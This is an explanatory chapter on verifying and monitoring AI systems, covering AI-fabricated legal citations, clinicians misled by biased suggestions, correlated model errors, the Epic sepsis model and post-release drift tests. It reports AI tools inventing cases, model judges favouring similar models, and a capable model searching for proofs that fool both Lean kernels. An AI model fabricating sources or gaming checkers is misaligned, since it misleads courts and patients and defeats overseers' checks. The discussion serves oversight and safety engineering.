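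These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Charlotin also says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't cover all fake citations. A fabricated case that nobody noticed can't appear in it. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Most involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case, so the figures are weaker evidence about professional lawyers. Looking up a citation catches only the crudest mistake. Hicks points out that AI also produces arguments that hurt the client in ways a lawyer has to read closely to notice.

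Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) draws on a High Court judgment to describe how a fabricated citation got past several professionals in England. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had charged a boy over something he allegedly did when he was 11, and his solicitors asked for a review. On 21 April 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue and wrote a record of the reasons, which referred three times to *R v J*, a case that does not exist. Six days later, the Chief Crown Prosecutor for the area confirmed the decision. The error was discovered only after the CPS disclosed the record on 7 October and the boy's lawyers read it.

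The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error hadn't changed the outcome. The Guardian, not the court, traced the citation to an AI answer in an internet search. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) already had a rule against this. *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, reports that the CPS said people must check AI results and that it doesn't use AI to make legal decisions. Rose (2026) notes in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that this was the second such incident at the CPS.

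The confirming official presumably read the record to judge whether the decision was reasonable, and a made-up case with a plausible name and number would not make it look unreasonable. The boy's lawyers, however, had a strong reason to look for mistakes. An organisation that relies on human checking should make someone responsible for opening each source, since a second signature on the whole document may add very little.

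The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of suspected and confirmed AI hallucination cases in the United Kingdom, which had reached 100 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). Lee thinks these may be only a small part of the total, because many lower courts don't publish their decisions.

### Doctors and wrong suggestions

A radiologist checking the X-ray network's output has a harder task than a lawyer checking citations, because the radiologist cannot look up the answer. The network's suggestion can also change what the radiologist sees in the image.

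*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how a model's suggestions affected the diagnoses of 457 clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients, they also saw the model's suggestions. The researchers had deliberately biased some of these suggestions, for example by making the model lean towards pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

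| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---:|
| No suggestions | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model, with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model, with explanations | 63.9% |

The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. When the model was biased, the highlighted parts were often plainly irrelevant, which should have been a warning, but the explanations made no significant difference. On these figures, a hospital would do better without the model's suggestions if the model were biased for more than about a fifth of its patients ($2.9/(2.9+11.3)$).

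Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced doctors too, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Both studies took place outside ordinary practice, where doctors might take more care or be more rushed.

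The hospital can prevent some of this by having radiologists record their own findings before they see the network's. The network would then reduce missed collapses, but it would save no time, as with any full check.

### Errors over many steps

An agent that repairs a program or arranges a trip has to get many steps right. If each step succeeds with probability 99%, the steps are independent and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing 70 steps is

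$$0.99^{70} \approx 49\%$$

Now add a check after each step that catches and repairs nine errors in ten. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves an error behind, and the chance rises to

$$0.999^{70} \approx 93\%$$

A check after each step is therefore very valuable, but the calculation can mislead in both directions. Suppose the agent makes no errors on 90% of its tasks and gets 10% of the steps wrong on the rest. Its average success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes about 90% of its tasks, not 49%, because the errors are concentrated in a few of them. The same check raises the completion rate only from 90% to 95%. If the agent fails on the hard tasks because it misunderstands them, a check that relies on the same model may not help at all.

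The assumption also fails when the agent notices an error later. If it finds at step 40 that step 10 was wrong, it can go back, so the task isn't lost and 49% is too pessimistic. But redoing 30 steps carries a 26% chance of at least one new error, and the agent can't take back an email or restore a deleted file that had no copy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that language models make more errors when the text they are working from contains their own mistakes. A check that removes errors early may therefore help more than the formula implies.

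If the result can be reliably checked only at the end, the agent can start again after each failure. If each attempt has a 49% chance of success, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. But attempts at the same task are rarely independent, since the same misinterpretation of the request may cause all five to fail.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, publishes estimates that help test the step-by-step picture. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the task lengths at which the model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimates in November 2025 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These lengths are out of date because newer models can complete much longer tasks, but the large gap between them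 is informative.

If errors struck independently at a constant rate per minute of work, the 80% length would be about a third of the 50% length:

$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The simple formula predicts that the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate of that length. The model failed more often on short tasks than the formula predicts and less often on long ones, probably because some short tasks are hard for it and some long ones are easy. On tasks four times as long as those it completes half the time, the formula predicts 6% success, while METR's fitted curve implies about 31%. METR's estimates are also imprecise, and the 95% interval for the 50% length ran from under 2 hours to over 20. A manager who needs an agent to succeed four times in five should plan around METR's 80% length and test the agent on the actual job,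 because dividing the work into short tasks won't make the hard ones easy.

### Second opinions that repeat the same mistake

The hospital could buy a second network and send any image on which the two disagree to a radiologist. This would not catch collapses that both networks miss, and even separately trained networks can share weaknesses. If each network misses 10% of collapses, and the second misses 60% of those the first misses, then 6% of collapses get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

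Knight and Leveson measured this effect in ordinary software in a 1986 experiment, which Butler and Finelli used to argue against claims of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification, which was to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions failed on about 700 inputs each on average, and six never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight versions failed together.

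Voting still reduced errors. The published counts imply that at least two of three versions chosen at random would have been wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, an error rate 19 times lower than a single version's. If the failures had been independent, the figure would have been about one in a million. The versions shared no code, but some inputs were difficult for many of the programmers, who made similar mistakes.

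Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion, and also found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. These studies predate the newest models, but they give buyers good reason not to treat two models that agree as two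 independent opinions.

Checking a proof with a second Lean kernel, the program that verifies proofs, failed in one case and then proved useful. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's official kernel and nanoda, a separately written one, both accepted the disproof, although it was false. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design.

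Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, warned that an independent checker may turn out not to work either, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in security had found several more mistakes in the official Lean kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Nanoda's developers had also fixed its own bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would probably have rejected the disproof.

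Multiplying failure rates is especially misleading when someone is searching for a way past the checks. Two kernels may each fail on a tiny share of ordinary proofs, but a capable model looking for a flawed proof that both will accept doesn't submit ordinary ones. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, hadn't seen an AI agent try this without being asked to, but still thought the real remedy was a checker that had itself been proven correct. Breitner built one, con-leche, with Claude's help. Its correctness proof can't rule out faults in the compiler, so Breitner also made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, considers it very unlikely that both compilers have the same fault. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

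A hospital that wants a useful second opinion should therefore look for one with different weaknesses, such as a network trained on CT-confirmed cases from other hospitals, or a different kind of scan. It can measure how much the weaknesses overlap by counting how many of the first network's misses the second method finds.

### A simple backup that takes over

Engineers can also limit harm without checking whether each output is right. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a system in which a complex controller runs while conditions stay within set limits, and a simple, well-understood one takes over when they approach those limits. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight-control software was backed up by a second controller based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

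Suppose a network flies a drone that must stay at least 50 metres above the ground. The backup measures height and speed, and it can do only one thing, which is to pull up. It needs half a second to react and then slows the descent by 10 metres per second every second. If the drone is descending at 40 metres per second, it loses

$$40 \times 0.5 + \frac{40^2}{2 \times 10} = 100 \text{ metres}$$

before it levels off, so the backup must take over at 150 metres. Nobody needs to know why the network was diving. But at 60 metres per second the drone would lose 210 metres and hit the ground, so the limit has to depend on speed, or something other than the network has to restrict the speed.

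The backup bounds the harm only if several conditions hold. A safe action must still be available whenever the limit is reached, even after the delay. The backup must have its own sensors, or a fault that gives the network wrong readings could affect the backup too. The network must be unable to switch the backup off. It must also be safe for the backup to take over at the wrong moment. Boeing's MCAS, software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high, acted on readings from a single faulty sensor in each of two crashes that together killed 346 people.

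If these conditions hold, the backup makes it much easier to show that accidents are rare. Suppose the network reaches the limit once in 1,000 flight hours and the backup fails once in 10,000 takeovers. The drone then crashes for this reason about once in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate directly would take 30 million flight hours without a crash. Showing that the backup is reliable enough takes 30,000 successful takeovers, which engineers can run in a good simulator. The simulated takeovers have to resemble the situations the network actually gets into, which may be stranger than the ones a human pilot would cause.

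For the X-ray network, the hospital can write a simple rule that doesn't use the image. For example, it might send a radiologist every X-ray of a patient with low blood oxygen or a recent chest injury, whatever the network's answer. Suppose this covers 300 of the 500 collapses that the network would miss. The radiologists, who miss 8%, would find 276 of those 300, leaving 224 missed. The rule gives no firm limit on the harm to any one patient, because no simple measurement can rule out a collapsed lung in the way that height and speed can be used to calculate whether a drone can still pull up. A young, otherwise healthy person with a collapsed lung can have a normal oxygen reading.

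## Watching for failure after release

The hospital's tests, thresholds and backup rule depend on X-rays taken before release. Scanners, patients and working habits will change afterwards, so the hospital has to keep checking that the network still works.

To detect failures after release, a hospital that uses a network to read X-rays should store each image and record which scanner took it, the network's version and score, what the staff did, and any later diagnosis, for example from a CT scan. The hospital can then test whether newer images differ from earlier ones, estimate the network's current accuracy, and correct that estimate as diagnoses arrive.

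The hospital should also decide before release which results will make it act. Afterwards, the vendor and the staff who chose the network will both have reasons to explain away a bad month. A simple plan might look like this:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The images or the alarm rate change | Radiologists read an extra random sample of images |
| Most new misses come from one scanner or group of patients | Radiologists read those images without the network while the vendor retrains it |
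| Detection falls below a limit set in advance, with no clear cause | The hospital withdraws the network |

The vendor can correct every copy of the network at once, as Waymo does in its software recalls, but a retrained network needs its own test. The hospital can withdraw the network only if it still has enough radiologists to read 100,000 images a year.

### Testing whether the images have changed

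A two-sample test checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Suppose the hospital takes the network's scores for 200 old images and 200 new ones. For every possible score, it works out the share of old images below that score and the share of new images below it, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With $n$ images in each sample and no real change, the gap exceeds

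$$1.36\sqrt{2/n}$$

only about 5% of the time. For 200 images, that limit is 13.6 percentage points. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, cite earlier work in which tests like this on a network's outputs reliably detected changes such as cropping and rotation from about 200 images.

A detected change may be harmless. With 10,000 images in each sample, the limit falls to 1.9 points, so the test will detect a scanner update that makes every image slightly brighter, even if the network still works well on them.

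The test can also miss a harmful change. Only 5% of emergency images show a collapse, so even if the network's scores for all the collapse images changed completely, no gap would grow by more than 5 percentage points. With 200 images in each sample, the test would usually miss a change that small. Concept shift may leave both the images and the scores unchanged. Any test that reduces an image to a few numbers will also miss changes that don't affect those numbers.

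Counting alarms has similar problems. If detection falls from 90% to 80%, the share of images that raise an alarm falls only from 9.25% to 8.75%. Noticing that would take about 20,000 images, or more than ten weeks. The hospital might then misjudge the cause, because the alarm rate would fall just as far if the network were working as well as before and the share of patients with a collapse had dropped from 5% to 4.4%.

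### A test for harmful changes

Ginsberg and colleagues designed a test, the Detectron, to ignore harmless changes. It builds on PQ learning, in which a network abstains when another rule that fits the training data would give a different answer. The developers train a second network to agree with the first on the training images and disagree with it as often as possible on a batch of new images. They do the same with a batch of old images that neither network has seen. If disagreeing is much easier on the new batch, the training data probably don't determine the right answers there.

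Agreeing on the training images has to take priority over disagreeing on the new ones, so the method gives each new image a small weight. With ten new images, each has a weight of 1/11, so disagreeing on all ten counts for less than agreeing on one more training image.

In the scanner example, if the first network flags the mark, the second can disagree by flagging the line instead, as in PQ learning. If the new images were only a little brighter, the second network would probably have few ways to disagree.

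The Detectron did better than earlier methods on several kinds of data, especially with as few as ten new examples. An alarm means the network's answers are poorly supported, though they may still be right. Like PQ learning, the Detectron can't detect concept shift.

### Estimating accuracy before diagnoses arrive

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the network's average confidence on the new images, but it works only if the network is calibrated. Because calibration often fails under shift, other methods adjust the estimate using old images with known answers. One method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old images above it equals the network's accuracy on those images. The share of new images above the same threshold is then the estimated accuracy on the new images. For example, if the network was right on 95% of old images and 95% of them had a confidence above 0.7, the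 threshold is 0.7. If 90% of new images are above 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 90%.

Another approach compares several networks. In 2022, Baek and colleagues reported that when networks' accuracies on old and new data fall on a line, as in the work of Miller and colleagues, the rates at which pairs of networks agree often fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so developers can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

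A more cautious method estimates the worst case. Much like the Detectron, it trains a second network, the "critic", to agree with the first on old images and disagree with it on new ones. The estimated upper limit on the error on new images is the error on old images plus the increase in disagreement, with an allowance for sampling. Suppose the first network errs on 5% of old images, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old images and 12% of new ones. With 10,000 images of each kind and 95% confidence, the allowance is 2.7 points, so the limit is 5 + (12 − 2) + 2.7 = 17.7%.

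Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that this can be needlessly pessimistic. Where old and new images look alike, training pushes the critic to agree and disagree at the same time. Their version stops rewarding disagreement on new images that resemble old ones, and it gave tighter limits that still usually held. The limit assumes that one rule is right for both old and new images, and that this rule disagrees with the network no more than the critic does. They also warn that methods which give a single estimate often overstate accuracy when the shift is large.

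### Results from ODP-Bench

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test datasets. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted accuracy and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which ranges from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). They counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

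| Dataset | What differs from training | Average correlation | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10-C | Added noise, blur and similar damage | 0.75 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.71 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Remade test set | 0.57 | 5 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour slides from another hospital | 0.19 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Birds against unusual backgrounds | 0.06 | 1 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays from the worst-served group | −0.25 | 1 |

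(One method ranked the models nearly backwards on most datasets, which lowers the averages in the first few rows.)

On the chest X-rays, the agreement-based method had a correlation of −0.53, so a hospital that used it to choose a network would tend to choose a worse one. Yu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts made the models overconfident. In a collection of celebrity photographs, for example, most of the blond people were women, and the models confidently labelled blond men as not blond. When the researchers tested single categories of picture without such a strong shortcut, the average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79. The failures therefore seem to come from the shortcuts, and not just from testing on one part of the data.

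No method can avoid this problem without an assumption about the right answers. If a network flags only images with the mark, it clears every image that has a line but no mark. Its accuracy on those images is 0% if the lines are collapsed lungs and 100% if they are folds of skin. The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so any estimate of accuracy based on them is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one case.

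Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, looked for warnings even earlier, in the training records. Monin added a coloured pixel to the corner of handwritten digits as a shortcut, much like the scanner's mark, then used a simple predictor to forecast whether a network would soon start to do worse on digits without the pixel. The predictor was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 58% of the time on a different network design. Building it also required training runs in which the failure was already known, so a hospital couldn't yet use it to foresee a new kind of failure.

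### How many confirmed cases it takes

Confirmed diagnoses avoid these assumptions, but they take time to collect. Suppose the network missed 10% of collapses at release and now misses 20%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed collapses is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} + 0.842\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8}}{0.2 - 0.1}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

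The hospital would raise the alarm at 12 or more misses among the 69. (Because misses come in whole numbers, the exact chances are 75% and 4%.)

The emergency department sees about 14 collapses a day, so it takes five days to see 69. At routine check-ups, where 1% of images show a collapse, it takes nearly four weeks. A smaller fall in the detection rate takes longer to notice. If the network met the hospital's target of detecting 95% of collapses and then fell to 90%, the hospital would need about 150 cases to notice.

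These times assume that radiologists read every image. If they can check only 50 randomly chosen images a day, finding 69 collapses takes four weeks in the emergency department and four and a half months at check-ups. By then, the network will have missed about 38 more collapses than it would have at its old rate, and the radiologists will have caught only about seven of those.

### Checking after every case

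A hospital that ran the 69-case test every five days would run it 73 times a year. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It would need a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checking.

One such test works like a series of bets. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the miss rate has risen from 10% to 20%. After each confirmed collapse, it multiplies the stake by 2 if the network missed it (20%/10%) and by about 0.89 if the network found it (80%/90%). If the miss rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

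$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 1$$

so the stake doesn't grow on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a stake in a fair game like this has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check after every case, for as long as it likes, and raise the alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the miss rate is 20% from the start, that takes about 75 cases on average, which is hardly more than the fixed test needs.

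After a long period of good performance, the stake has shrunk to almost nothing, so it takes a long time to recover when the network gets worse. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed a remedy for use in factories, which here means resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms will then happen eventually, but with an alarm level of 5,000 they come at least 5,000 cases apart on average, or a year in the emergency department. Noticing a fall to 80% detection takes about 180 cases, or two weeks.

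*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes checking medical prediction models after every new patient, and notes that researchers studying such models had not yet adopted this long-established statistical approach.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model isn't a neural network (its first version is a weighted sum of features), but hospitals have to monitor it in much the same way as one.

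Epic developed its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of it on almost 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where its AUC was 0.63. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients yet missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct.

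Much of the gap came from different definitions of a correct prediction. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The model could therefore score well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives figures that fit this explanation. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time, but only 63% when limited to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when limited to data from before they ordered a blood culture.

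Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and hadn't tuned the model to the hospital. The threshold doesn't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold chosen. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more patients. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, which is a real benefit but amounts to only about one in every 38 patients who triggered an alert.

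The COVID-19 pandemic then changed which patients were in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the rise was to be expected, because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Pausing them was reasonable even if they were accurate, because accurate alerts can still overwhelm staff.

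*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model's AUCs in tests at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

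In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, built from decision trees that each hospital can train on its own data. The new version also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold in each one so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases.

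| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better everywhere than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But most alerts were still false, and a threshold that worked at Emory would have missed far too many patients at Michigan. The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model found only about 42% of all cases there.

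Measuring a model already in use is difficult because staff respond to its predictions. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, explain that if clinicians prevent an outcome the model correctly predicted, the prediction looks wrong in the records. If 100 alerts are correct and early treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of those patients, the records will show 40 false alarms. An alert can also help to create the diagnosis that confirms it, because Sepsis-3 records count a patient as infected only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the alert may prompt those orders.

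A hospital can avoid both problems by first running the model silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run covering 198,494 patient visits at Mass General Brigham in 2024. Weekly checks found no decline in performance over nearly six months. On the same patients, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. At one threshold, the model found 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, and 11% of its alerts were correct. The AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a lactate test, which can indicate that clinicians suspect sepsis.

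In August 2025, Epic said that 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### Legal duties to monitor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI products as devices. Since December 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, together with the device. In guidance finalised for AI in December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. If the X-ray vendor expects to retrain its network for portable scanners, it can get permission in advance.

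Such a plan covers changes to the product, but patients and scanners can change while the product stays the same. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but they may never learn that their software missed a collapse. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for monitoring after release.

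*SMART*, a proposal for documenting medical AI, includes a sample plan with fixed triggers. The manufacturer reviews the model every quarter and retests it if the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72. Fixed triggers are a good idea, but a quarterly review would be too slow for the emergency department. If detection fell to 80% just after one review, the network would miss about 125 extra collapses before the next review.

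The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan, and to report serious incidents. Organisations that use the systems will also have to monitor them and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the rules for uses such as hiring were postponed to December 2027, with the main duties unchanged. The rules for medical devices will apply from August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the changes as mostly cosmetic and argues that the law still demands too much of high-risk systems.

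Since 2021, the EU's medical device rules have required manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, so the X-ray vendor can't wait until 2028 to start monitoring in Europe. But neither the American nor the European rules set a limit on how far detection may fall before a hospital must stop using a network. The hospital should therefore put its own limits in the contract, along with the right to see each version's test results and to receive notice before the vendor changes anything.
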